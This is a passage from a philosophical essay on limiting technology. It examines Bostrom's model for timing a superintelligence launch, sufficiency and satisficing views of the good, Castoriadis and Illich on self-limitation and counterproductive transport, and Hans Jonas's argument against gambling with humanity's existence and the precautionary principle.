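Delays are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, people soon have the safety they were waiting for, and if it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting.

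Even a small reduction in risk can justify a delay. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and 0.75 per cent of people die each year. Launching today gives each person an 80 per cent chance of benefiting. If the launch is delayed by a year and the risk falls to p, the average chance is 0.9925 × (1 − p), because 99.25 per cent of people are still alive. This is higher than 0.8 when p is below about 19.4 per cent, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

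Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, which raises the required cut to about two points. He chose that rate because a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year gives an average of 40 more years of life. But actual deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer people die in any one year. A 2.5 per cent rate would mean more than half a million deaths a day, while Bostrom's own figure is 170,000, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population.

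This makes a large difference to the best delay. In Bostrom's model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and s the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, his death rate gives a launch threshold of 18.6 per cent. It takes eight months for the risk to fall that far from 20 per cent. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, the threshold is about 6 per cent, and reaching it takes a little over eleven years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, which would shorten the wait somewhat, but eight months is still much too short on the model's own principles.

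Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research would reduce the risk from AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which AI development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A laboratory that began with only safety research, delaying development by at most a year, could reduce this to 8 per cent. A reduction that large would easily justify the delay, but without measurements, the scenario relies on one forecasting group's judgments.

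Bostrom expects such research to be most productive once developers have a system ready to test. He would therefore move quickly until then and pause before using it widely, usually for months or a few years. He adds that a badly designed pause could push work into secret programmes or become a permanent ban, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Clark (2026) read the paper less cautiously, introducing it in *Import AI 445* with the words "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

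### What the sum leaves out

The biggest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is everyone not yet born. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rose from eight months to eleven years, even with Bostrom's high death rate. Another commenter objected that, by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting approach as the whole truth, and wanted to work out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies.

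Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the years are distributed. A third commenter pointed out that killing 97 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years scores the same as taking a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone for the same gain. Both score slightly higher than leaving people with 40 years each, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that passing this test doesn't make a risk acceptable. His later models allow for people who value extra years less once they have many. The best date also varies by person, since a woman of 85 is less likely than her granddaughter to survive a ten-year wait.

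In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A surgeon also needs the patient's permission, however good the odds, and here the risk falls on everyone. The philosopher Hans Jonas would not allow anyone to gamble with all of humanity at any odds.

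Finally, the choice between superintelligence and the present death rate leaves out other ways of keeping people alive. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Several commenters asked how likely such a breakthrough is, and he gave no figure. Less powerful AI might help produce the breakthrough, in which case a ceiling on AI would deprive each person of much less than 1,400 years of life.

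### Whether any amount is enough

All these calculations assume that more good is always better. Michael Slote, an American moral philosopher, rejected that assumption in a 1984 paper and then in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He took the word *satisficing* from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for people who accept a good enough option because finding the best one would take too long. A house-hunter who satisfices in Simon's sense would still take a better house if someone showed her one. Slote instead imagined a man who has had a good lunch and turns down a snack he knows he would enjoy. The man isn't dieting or saving his appetite, but is satisfied as he is. Slote thought this was rational, and that morality might likewise let people do enough good instead of the most they can.

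Philip Pettit replied to Slote that someone who admits that one option is better has no reason to choose the other. If the man dislikes being greedy, then refusing the snack is better for him, and he is still maximising. Ben Bradley added in 2006 that satisficing would let people prevent good for no reason, as long as enough remained. A nurse who had cured ninety patients out of a hundred could pour the last ten doses down the sink. Slote's man gives up only his own snack, but Bradley's objection is strong when the loss falls on other people, as it does when an inventor decides that the world has enough medicine and leaves others ill.

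In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that morality requires everyone to have enough, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether some have more than others. Suppose ten people each need five doses of a drug to survive, and there are only forty doses. If the doses were divided equally, all ten people would die, but giving five doses each to eight people would save those eight. On Frankfurt's account, a person has enough when it is reasonable for him to be content without more. More might still benefit him, but he has no active interest in getting it.

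The political philosopher Paula Casal pointed out in 2007 that views like Frankfurt's can combine two claims: that it matters greatly to bring people up to the level of enough, and that benefits above that level don't matter. Only the second claim gives anyone a reason to stop improving things, and only for people who already have enough. A believer in sufficiency and a maximiser would both keep working on a malaria vaccine while children still die of the disease, but they would disagree about whether it matters to provide a third car to someone who already has enough.

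They might also disagree about very long lives. Bostrom considers the view, which he calls the "full cup", that a person gains little from living far beyond about seventy. He replies that this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to have excellent health. The study is good evidence that eighty years are not enough for most people, but it can't show that nobody would ever have enough, since nobody has lived to 900 in good health. Bostrom's results depend on how much those distant years are worth. In his basic model, if the risk is 50 per cent and waiting would not reduce it, the best choice is to launch at once, but if each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch.

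Even a person who always wants more should accept less risk as she gains more. Someone with 40 years left maximises her expected years by accepting up to a 33 per cent risk of death for another twenty. If she had 1,400 years left, she should accept at most 1.4 per cent for the same gain, although she values each year as much as before. The economist Charles Jones reached a related conclusion about societies. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives while staying alive remains valuable, so under some assumptions they do best to restrain growth for safety. A maximiser can therefore have a principled reason to refuse a dangerous improvement, but not one that is safe and free, unless it takes away something she failed to count.

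## Limits chosen for the sake of freedom

An improvement can take away freedom, and some writers claim that people become freer by setting limits. The claim sounds odd because limits also take away freedom, by forbidding things. These writers often begin with the ancient Greeks, who called going too far *hubris*.

In Aeschylus's play *The Persians* (472 BC), King Xerxes gets his army from Asia into Europe by lashing boats together across the Dardanelles. After he loses the war, his father's ghost says he lost because he had put a sacred strait in chains and imagined that he could master Poseidon, the god of the sea. His hubris was to overstep a limit that the gods had set and the audience recognised.

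Turkey opened a suspension bridge over the same strait in March 2022. Opponents complained about the tolls and the cost to the treasury, but they couldn't have stopped the work by arguing that the water belonged to Poseidon. Many people still think that some technologies offend God, but they can't settle a public argument that way because their fellow citizens don't all believe in the same God or agree about what he wants.

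### A society with no outside measure

Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek philosopher and psychoanalyst, thought the Athenians were already in much the same position. According to an essay on Castoriadis in Public Seminar, people can commit hubris, unlike theft, only where no fixed rule tells them how far is too far. Castoriadis (1983), in *The Greek Polis and the Creation of Democracy*, illustrated the danger with Sophocles's *Antigone*. King Creon forbids the burial of Antigone's brother, a traitor, and she buries him anyway. Both have reasons, but Creon's son tells his father that he is wrong to think that he alone can be right.

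Castoriadis, in *The Rising Tide of Insignificancy*, starts from the claim that people have made all their laws. Most societies have hidden this from themselves by crediting their laws to ancestors, God, the course of history or the market. He calls these societies *heteronomous*, or governed by another's law. In an *autonomous* society, people know that they made the law and can change it, and they won't accept a limit merely because a priest or an economist announces it. But he adds that "all of us together cannot do just anything". Once people have stopped deferring to outside authorities, nobody else can hold them back from a disastrous decision, so they must restrain themselves or carry on until a catastrophe stops them.

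A believer will reject the starting point, because if God has forbidden something, the limit exists whether or not anybody recognises it. Castoriadis could answer that people still have to agree on what God forbade and write it into law, so in practice they set the limit themselves.

The Athenians had procedures for limiting themselves. A citizen could prosecute a man who had persuaded the Assembly to pass an illegitimate law, and a popular court would then judge the law the people had voted for. Castoriadis also mentions a rule, reported by Aristotle, that kept residents of a border district from voting on war with the neighbouring city, because they would have had to choose between Athens's interest and their own olive trees. To show how strange such a rule seems now, he imagines someone proposing that French deputies from wine-growing districts should not vote on wine.

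These procedures did not always work, because people can have good means of limiting themselves and still not use them. In 416 BC the Athenians captured the island of Melos, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The next year Euripides staged *The Trojan Women*, in which Greek victors treat the people of Troy in much the same way. Public Seminar presents the play as an example of the self-criticism that Castoriadis thought self-limitation needed. Within months, the citizens who had watched it sent a large fleet to conquer Sicily and lost nearly all of it.

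Castoriadis contrasted self-limitation with the dream of unlimited rational mastery, the hope that reason and technology will eventually bring everything under human control. He called the result "pseudomastery" because nobody directs the whole process. A chemist may control a reaction to a hundredth of a degree, but no one has decided how many new chemicals should end up in the rivers. He also thought that producers made whatever they could sell at a profit, then created the need for it. Public Seminar adds that in his view Marxists had taken the same dream from capitalism, since they too measured liberation by growth in production. Castoriadis didn't want to end research, because he thought people who gave up knowledge would give up part of what makes them free. He thought they should keep inquiring and pay attention to the possible consequences of what they learn.

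All this shows that a free society must be able to stop, but not that it must actually stop anything. Suppose the people of an island spend a year debating whether to admit cars, listen to everyone, and vote for cars. They have governed themselves just as fully as if they had voted against. A defender of Castoriadis can reply that it is hard to believe in an ability that nobody ever uses. A man who has had a drink every day for thirty years may be right that he could quit whenever he liked, but his friends have reason to doubt it.

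It also matters who sets the limit. Castoriadis feared that after an ecological disaster, authoritarian governments would impose harsh restrictions on a frightened population. A petrol ration of ten litres a week saves the same amount of fuel whether a general decrees it or voters approve it in a referendum, but people are limiting themselves only if they voted for it.

But some voters will lose the referendum, and they may have a different idea of how to live. The liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin worried that a state that pursues a common idea of the good life will end up forcing it on people who don't share it. Castoriadis replied that politics should aim at freedom and leave happiness to each person, but he denied that any law could avoid values altogether. Legislators who punish theft with prison are comparing money with liberty, and ministers who write a budget are deciding which activities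 deserve support. By the same reasoning, a government that sets no limit on cars has made a choice about how people beside the road will live.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants laws that affect all ways of life equally. Liberals who follow John Rawls instead ask that the *reasons* for basic laws be ones that citizens with different ideals could accept. They could support a speed limit because it lets children cross the road safely, but they would object if the government's only reason was that slow living is nobler. The objection therefore rules out some reasons for a limit but not others.

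### Stopping before anything runs out

The ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, who draws on Castoriadis, argues in *Limits* (2019) that the common case for limits, that something is running out, is a mistake environmentalists inherited from Thomas Malthus. Most people remember Malthus for warning in 1798 that population would outrun food. Kallis reads him as a defender of growth who took for granted that people would always want more than they had, and who thought scarcity was useful because it made them work. Malthus even opposed contraception, partly because he feared it would make people idle.

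Kallis sees limits as choices about how to live. A lake that yields a hundred fish a year constrains a village only if the villagers want more than that, so they can deal with a shortage either by looking for another lake or by wanting less. He treats climate change similarly. The ground holds far more coal, oil and gas than people can burn without wrecking the climate, so they won't run out of fuel in time to prevent the damage.

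He overstates the point if he means that scarcity is only a matter of attitude. The villagers did not choose how many fish the lake yields, and no vote changes how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet. People can choose, however, whether to go up to such a limit or stay well short of it. Even so, a limit that depends on scarcity lasts only as long as the scarcity does. If engineers produced cheap, clean and endless energy, a campaigner who had argued only from shortage would have no argument left. In *Energy and Equity*, Illich (1973) insisted that people should limit their energy use even then, because using large amounts harms their relations with each other.

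Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist who exposed the Soviet labour camps, based his case on conscience. In his 1974 essay "Repentance and Self-Limitation in the Life of Nations", he defined freedom as restricting oneself for the sake of others. He thought that nations should first repent of the harm they had done and then stop expanding, and that Russia in particular should give up its ambitions abroad and look after its own neglected north-east. His reasons were Christian, so Castoriadis would have said that Solzhenitsyn took his law from outside, though both could have voted for the same limit. It is hard to see how a nation repents, since the people who did the harm, those who profited from it and those who would have to give something up are often different people.

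Jacques Ellul, who had described technique as a process that drives itself, responded by proposing what he called an ethics of non-power. Non-power differs from powerlessness because it means choosing not to use a power one has, as when a strong swimmer decides to stay out of a river. Ellul wanted people to agree not to do everything they could. A devout Protestant, he took as his model Jesus, who says in Matthew's gospel that he could call on legions of angels to prevent his arrest but does not do so. One difficulty is that people have to make this choice again each time they are tempted to use the power.

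### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He doesn't trust himself to resist it, so he has his men tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story to define binding oneself as doing something now to make it more likely that one will act in a certain way later. The person has to take a positive step that works through something outside her own head, and taking it must be easier than resisting the temptation would be when it comes.

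A captain who sails past the Sirens untied, firmly resolved not to steer towards them, is only refraining, whereas one tied to the mast is bound. Ellul's non-power is a form of refraining. A laboratory director who promises not to run an experiment is also refraining, but if she dismantles the equipment she binds herself, at least until somebody buys replacements. Refraining leaves people free to change their minds, for good reasons or bad. Binding protects them from weakness, but it also holds them to the limit when they have good reason to abandon it.

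Ulysses also stopped his crew's ears with wax, without asking whether they wanted to hear the song. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster conceded that politics often looks more like this, and quoted the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try to bind only others. If 60 per cent of a town votes for a speed limit, the majority may see itself as Ulysses, choosing its own restraint, but it also restrains the 40 per cent who didn't vote for the limit.

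People who are not yet born have even less say. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who made a law would be dead after nineteen years, and argued that every law should lapse then. Madison replied that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens, and that a government that kept expiring would be unstable. Castoriadis's view leads to a position closer to Jefferson's. If an autonomous society can always change its laws, no generation can settle a question for good. A generation can educate its children to govern themselves, which Castoriadis thought essential to democracy, but children who have learned to question laws will also question the limits they inherit. A limit on a technology would be permanent only if each generation chose it again.

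Building something can also bind the next generation, often more tightly than refusing to build it, since people who inherit a town laid out for cars can hardly give up driving. But refusal isn't always the more reversible choice. If one generation declines to develop a vaccine, a later generation may still develop it, but that won't help the children who have died in the meantime.

### How faster cars can waste time

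The dissenting 40 per cent might accept a speed limit more readily if other people's speed reduced their freedom. Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic who worked in Mexico, thought it did. He argued that many tools help people up to a point and then begin to defeat their own purpose. He used the word "tool" for schools and hospitals as well as machines.

Mitcham (2023), in *Tools for Conviviality*, an essay on Illich's book of that name, describes two turning points that Illich saw in medicine and called watersheds. The first came around 1913, when a sick person began to have a better than even chance of being treated effectively by a doctor. The second came in the mid-1950s, when professional medicine began to cause disease as well as cure it. Mitcham gives the examples of hospital-acquired infections, drug-resistant bacteria and surgical complications. He thinks that more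 than half of medicine's effort may now go into problems that medicine created.

Those harms are real, but they don't show that medicine as a whole has passed the point where more of it does more harm than good. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 70 years in 1955 to nearly 79 in 2019, and the death rate from heart disease fell by more than half. Doctors deserve only part of the credit, since people also smoked less. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that medicine has been defeating its own purpose for seventy years.

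Illich later called this kind of self-defeat *counterproductivity*. A counterproductive school leaves its own pupils less able to learn, and a counterproductive transport system makes its own passengers lose time. Pollution is different because it is a side effect that may fall on somebody else. Illich's idea is stronger than Frankfurt's view that people can have enough, because Illich holds that more transport leaves the passenger worse off.

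Illich worked out the mechanism most fully for transport, where he argued that vehicles create distances that only vehicles can shrink. When a few people get fast vehicles, they can live and work further apart. Shops, schools and clinics then move to suit them, and a town that was once walkable spreads out. Roads cut through neighbourhoods and make walking dangerous. People who were happy on foot now need a vehicle to reach the same places, and they have to work longer to pay for it.

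At that stage cars have what Illich calls a *radical monopoly*. If Ford were the only make of car people could buy, it would have an ordinary monopoly, but people could still walk. Under a radical monopoly, they can buy any make they like but can no longer manage without a car. Langdon Winner similarly described all that people must supply to keep a technology running. Illich also points to Latin America, where many people had always gone barefoot, and this did not restrict them until schools, employers and public offices began to turn barefoot people away.

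Illich thought public ownership wouldn't help, and that even free high-speed trains for everyone would leave people unable to get around on foot. He preferred the bicycle. A cyclist goes three or four times as fast as a walker, uses a fifth of the energy to cover the same distance, and takes up little room. By his figures, moving 40,000 people across a bridge in an hour takes twelve lanes if they drive and two if they cycle.

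### Checking the 1,600 hours

Illich calculated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car and travelled 7,500 miles in it. That is about 4.7 miles an hour, not much faster than walking. The hours include driving, sitting in traffic, parking, looking for the parked car, and working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. They exclude time in garages, traffic courts and hospitals.

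It is reasonable to count the hours of work. If a man spends an hour earning the price of a journey, the journey has cost him that hour as surely as the time at the wheel. The calculation amounts to

effective speed = D / (T + C/w),

where D is the distance travelled in a year, T the hours spent driving and parking, C the yearly cost of the car and w the driver's hourly pay.

But the total looks too high. Illich gives no source for it and doesn't say how the hours divide up. Suppose the man drives for 300 hours a year, at an average of 25 miles an hour, and spends another 50 hours parking. That leaves 1,250 hours of work to pay for the car. A forty-hour week comes to 2,080 hours a year, so the car would take 60 per cent of his pay. American households at the time spent roughly a fifth of their budgets on transport. If he spent a fifth of his pay on the car, he would work 416 hours for it,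 and his effective speed would roughly double. The table shows what happens if the roads then become twice as fast, or if his pay doubles and the car costs the same.

| Case | Driving and parking | Earning the money | Total hours | Effective miles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illich's figure | Not given | Not given | 1,600 | 4.7 |
| A fifth of pay goes on the car | 350 | 416 | 766 | 9.8 |
| The same, with roads twice as fast | 200 | 416 | 616 | 12.2 |
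| The same, with pay twice as high | 350 | 208 | 558 | 13.4 |

Much of his point still holds, because the corrected figure is still only about the pace of an unhurried cyclist. Doubling the speed of the traffic raises the effective speed by only a quarter, because drivers spend more than half of the hours earning the money. Richer drivers get a higher effective speed from the same car, which supports his claim that fast transport favours people whose time is already worth more.

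The calculation leaves out what people gain from travelling further. Illich says that people in countries without a transport industry travel about as fast on foot, and that they spend only 3 to 8 per cent of their time on it, compared with 28 per cent for the American. Eight per cent of a year's waking hours is about 470 hours, enough to walk some 1,600 miles. The American covers more than four times that distance. He needs some of the extra miles only because the shops have moved to the edge of town, but others let him visit his sister two hundred miles away, a trip a walker would hardly ever make.

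Later research gives Illich some support. In the 1970s the transport analyst Yacov Zahavi found that people in very different cities spent a little over an hour a day travelling. Where transport was faster, they mostly went further and saved little time. This fits Illich's claim that speed fails to save time. It does not fit his further claim that a society spends more and more time on travel as its fastest vehicles speed up, unless the extra hours are spent working.

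### The pig farmer and the passenger

Illich says that a development expert in a Land Rover looks down on the Indian peasant who walks his pigs to market, and that the expert's family spends much more of its day on transport. Critics could say that passages like this romanticise poverty. The peasant may well want the Land Rover. Chinese cities were full of bicycles when Illich praised them, and Chinese families have since bought hundreds of millions of cars.

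Illich's best reply is that countries can have too little equipment as well as too much. He called a country underequipped if it couldn't provide every citizen with a bicycle, good roads to ride it on, and free motorised public transport for longer journeys, and he considered such backwardness a scandal. Mitcham points out that he also approved of the telephone, and expected the tools of a better society to be far more efficient than primitive ones. But he wanted the free transport to go at bicycle speed. A woman in obstructed labour twenty miles from a surgeon would need eighty minutes to get there at 15 miles an hour, and twenty minutes at 60. Illich says that ambulances are the reason the clinic is so far away. That is a reason to build clinics nearer to patients, but she needs the fast ambulance until one is built.

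Illich could also be accused of paternalism, of restricting people for their own good. He describes the habitual passenger as an addict who can no longer imagine any other life. This is a poor defence, because it lets him dismiss everyone who disagrees with him as too damaged to judge. His idea of radical monopoly provides a much better one. A speed limit that protects people who want to walk or cycle is no more paternalist towards drivers than a ban on loud music at night is towards musicians. This defence works only where one person's use of a technology narrows another's choices, so it wouldn't justify limiting how fast someone drives alone on their own land.

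It is harder to say how much narrowing is too much. Illich put the critical speed at about 15 miles an hour and wrote that people became shorter of time wherever vehicles exceeded it. He offered little data and admitted that little existed. His own history fits the figure badly. He wrote that passenger trains gave the best return on the time people put into them in the mid-nineteenth century, when many already ran much faster than 15 miles an hour. Elsewhere he allowed that a transport system with a top speed of 25 miles an hour could be good.

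He thought research could identify only the rough range in which speed begins to take up more time than it saves and to crowd out walking. Each community would then set the exact limit through a political process, deciding how much inequality and hurry to accept in exchange for speed. Researchers can measure total hours, or the share of a town's jobs that people can reach on foot, but not how many hours a visit to a sister is worth. The range is therefore partly a matter of fact, provided people agree that they want to protect time and independence, but choosing a figure within it is a value judgment.

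At times Illich suggests something stronger, as when he says that a political process could identify a "natural dimension". Beck (2022), in *Ivan Illich*, traces this to the premise that human life has a form, a fitting proportion between people, their tools and their surroundings, which technology can improve up to a point and then break. If so, the threshold is a given limit, but an unusual one, because people can exceed it and suffer the consequences later. Castoriadis would have asked who had discovered this form and how others could check it. But Beck also notes that Illich didn't expect anyone to revive the myths that once restrained ambition, and wanted democratic politics to set limits instead. A town council could vote for a speed limit of 15 miles an hour even if its members disagreed about whether they had discovered the right speed or invented it.

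## The duty not to gamble with humanity's existence

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) worried about mistakes that nobody would be left to correct. A student of Martin Heidegger, he went into exile after the Nazis took power and fought them as a soldier in the British army. When he returned to his home town, he learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. Coronel Tarancón (2023) suggests in *La sabiduría del temor* that this loss helps to explain why Jonas wanted people to fear a catastrophe while they could still prevent it.

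Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, begins with *Antigone*, which Castoriadis used to illustrate hubris. Its chorus marvels that people cross the winter sea and plough the earth year after year, but takes for granted that they can do no lasting harm to either. Moral rules in such a world dealt with people who lived at the same time and fairly close together, and nobody needed science to follow them. Jonas argued that modern technology has changed this. Its effects can reach the whole planet, last for generations, and are often irreversible. They also accumulate, so past experience becomes a poor guide. Because the power to act has outgrown the ability to foresee the results, Jonas thought that ignorance, once an excuse, had become a reason for restraint.

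Jonas didn't think the older ethics could supply the rule people now needed. Immanuel Kant had told people to act only on principles they could consistently want everyone to follow. But a generation could, without inconsistency, decide to enjoy itself and let humanity end. He therefore proposed a new imperative, meant more for public policy than private conduct. People should act so that the effects of their action "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also put it as a prohibition: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

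### The argument about gambling

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, Jonas developed this into an argument about gambling. Everyone has to gamble with other people's interests to some extent, as a driver does by putting each pedestrian she passes at a small risk. Jonas objected to staking everything that other people have. He thought even that could sometimes be right to avert the greatest of evils, but never just to bring about a great good. *Hans Jonas* (Gabriel, 2018), a set of extracts from the German edition, includes the passage in which Jonas applies this to technology. He wrote that people undertake its great ventures to keep improving on what they already have, not to save it, so the exception doesn't cover these ventures.

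Jonas concluded that nobody may ever stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". When either is in danger, a forecast of disaster should outweigh a forecast of benefit, even if the evidence for both is equally good. But Jonas required the possibility of disaster to be well grounded, as Rendall (2017) points out in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*.

People also have to notice what they might lose. Jonas called his method for finding this out the *heuristics of fear*. His reason was that people know what they don't want much sooner than what they want (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). Few people could define privacy, for example, but anyone who imagines a police microphone in every bedroom sees at once that something valuable is missing.

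Ordinary fear doesn't help much here, because hardly anyone fears for the people who will live in 2300. According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), Jonas therefore wanted people to cultivate a different sort of fear. He thought they had a duty to imagine distant harms, using the best available science, and a further duty to let those harms move them. He knew that people who gave a successful warning would look foolish afterwards, and thought it unjust to mock them when their alarm had prevented the disaster. That is fair, but when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, a false alarm can also be mistaken for a successful warning.

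### A wager with numbers

Suppose plant breeders create a soil microbe that would raise harvests everywhere. They think it has a 99 per cent chance of working and a 1 per cent chance of spreading out of control, killing the world's plants and starving everyone. They value success at 50 units and count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000.

| Choice | If the microbe is safe (99%) | If it is not (1%) | Expected value |
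|---|---|---|---|
| Release it | +50 | −1,000 | +39.5 |
| Farm as before | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of releasing the microbe is 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 39.5, so someone who maximises expected value will release it, but under Jonas's rule the breeders must not release it.

Expected value and Jonas's rule could still disagree if the breeders put a higher figure on extinction. If they counted it as a loss of more than 4,950, expected value would favour refusal too. But if the chance of disaster then fell to one in a million, the loss would have to exceed about 50 million to give the same result. However bad the disaster, a low enough probability will outweigh it in the calculation, and Jonas does not allow that trade. Now suppose that failure would instead bankrupt one country for twenty years, and that the breeders also value this at −1,000. Every number in the table stays the same,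 but Jonas's rule no longer applies. The two methods disagree about the original case because failure there would leave nobody to recover from it.

Rendall defends Jonas while still using probabilities, adapting an example about fire insurance from the economist Martin Weitzman. Suppose a policy costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to a homeowner if her house burned down. One adviser puts the yearly chance of fire at one in 10,000 and another at one in 1,000, and she thinks the more optimistic adviser has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The policy is then worth 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $500, or $230, so she should buy it even though she thinks the worse forecast is probably wrong. She would not buy it if she relied only on the more optimistic adviser, whose forecast makes it worth $50.

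A government can take precautions against a predicted harm while its scientists keep testing the prediction as strictly as any other. This answers an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports, that giving extra weight to evidence of harm will distort science.

Insurance of this kind still depends on the odds, while Jonas's rule mostly doesn't. Rendall answers that people who want the best results often do better by following a rule than by calculating each time, and that they should rule out gambles with humanity so that nobody takes them lightly. For example, one release of the microbe has a 99 per cent chance of leaving humanity alive, but if twenty laboratories each made a similar bet, the chance would fall to 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, even though each laboratory's own risk was small.

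### When refusing is also a gamble

Jonas never used the term "precautionary principle", but Dinneen says scholars generally credit him with its theoretical foundation. The principle has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says only that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin drew up a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

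Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power to prevent accidents may get more coal smoke, and one that bans a new crop may leave people hungry. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these dangers and overlook the rest.

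His objection is awkward for Jonas, because refusing a technology can also put all of humanity at risk. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, observes that if astronomers foresaw a comet striking the earth in a hundred years, a duty to preserve humanity would oblige people to try to stop it. Jonas's exception for averting the greatest evil suggests that he would agree. But if the only means of stopping the comet might itself kill everyone, people would be risking humanity's existence whether or not they used it. An absolute ban on taking that risk could not help them choose, so they would have to compare the odds.

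Refusing a risky defence can be safer or more dangerous than building it. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth perhaps once in a hundred million years, which is about a one-in-a-million chance per century. If building a defence against them carried a one-time, one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity, refusing it would be safer for roughly the next thousand centuries, and people could wait until they saw an asteroid coming. Engineered plagues could be a much more urgent danger. If they had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each century, the risk from refusing an equally dangerous defence would exceed one in a thousand after ten years. Because an urgent danger can justify a risky technology, developers have an incentive to claim that a technology would save humanity when it would only improve people's lives. People should therefore ask how likely the danger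 is and whether something safer would also prevent it.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered Sunstein's kind of objection in 2006 by restricting precaution to certain cases. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. As a general rule it is far too timid. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The political philosopher John Rawls had described conditions under which maximin is reasonable, and Gardiner adopted them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, they are:

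- people can't estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, or only very unreliably;
- they care relatively little about gains above what maximin guarantees them;
- the options that maximin rejects have outcomes they could not accept;
- the outcomes are realistic threats.

For these conditions to hold, at least one option must have a worst outcome that people can accept, so Gardiner's principle never forbids every option. It doesn't apply to the comet, since both choices could end in extinction. It doesn't apply to the microbe either, because the breeders know the odds. Even if they didn't, whether the principle applied would depend on how well people were eating. In a famine, people would care a great deal about a better harvest, so the principle would not require them to refuse it.

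Mirror bacteria fit these conditions well. Biologists can explain how the bacteria might cause a catastrophe, but nobody has a reliable figure for the risk. People would lose little by refusing to create them, since they could still have mirror drugs, while the worst outcome of going ahead could be unbearable. Bostrom's dying patient fits the conditions badly, because someone who will soon die cares very much about gaining more than she has.

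People can have good evidence of how a disaster would happen without knowing how likely it is. Gardiner can therefore respond to a critic who says that nobody can call a threat realistic without some idea of its probability. Rendall uses the same point to answer the worry that almost anything might end the world. Television signals could conceivably attract hostile aliens, and cuts in carbon emissions could lead through economic depression to nuclear war. But scientists understand how higher emissions heat the planet, and have no comparable reason to think that cutting them is more dangerous. He thinks that only a small number of threats are both apocalyptic and well enough understood to need Jonas's rule, though he admits that the number may grow.

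### What "genuine human life" means

Jonas wanted to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence, but his imperative is much vaguer about essence. In his 1972 essay he worried about drugs that would make schoolchildren want to learn and electrodes that would calm aggressive people. He also doubted that very long lives would be good for humanity, because if people hardly ever died, they could have hardly any children, and the world would lose people who see it for the first time. He admitted to a "noticeable bias" and said he was only raising a question. But a government that took the word "genuine" seriously could use it to ban medicines that most people want.

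The heuristics of fear won't settle such cases, because people recoil from many things that they later accept. Many people were horrified by the idea of conceiving children in a laboratory dish, but millions of families now have children conceived this way. Those people were reacting to an unfamiliar method, and their horror was very weak evidence about what is essential to being human.

Jonas can also be read more narrowly. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes him as saying that the first thing people are responsible for is "the possibility of there being responsibility in the world". On that reading, a technology would destroy humanity's essence if it left nobody able to make decisions and answer for them. Drugging a whole population into permanent contentment would do so, even if everyone stayed healthy, but letting people live to 150 would not. This reading excludes most of the doubtful cases, though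 Jonas probably wanted to protect more.

### Whether biology can support the duty

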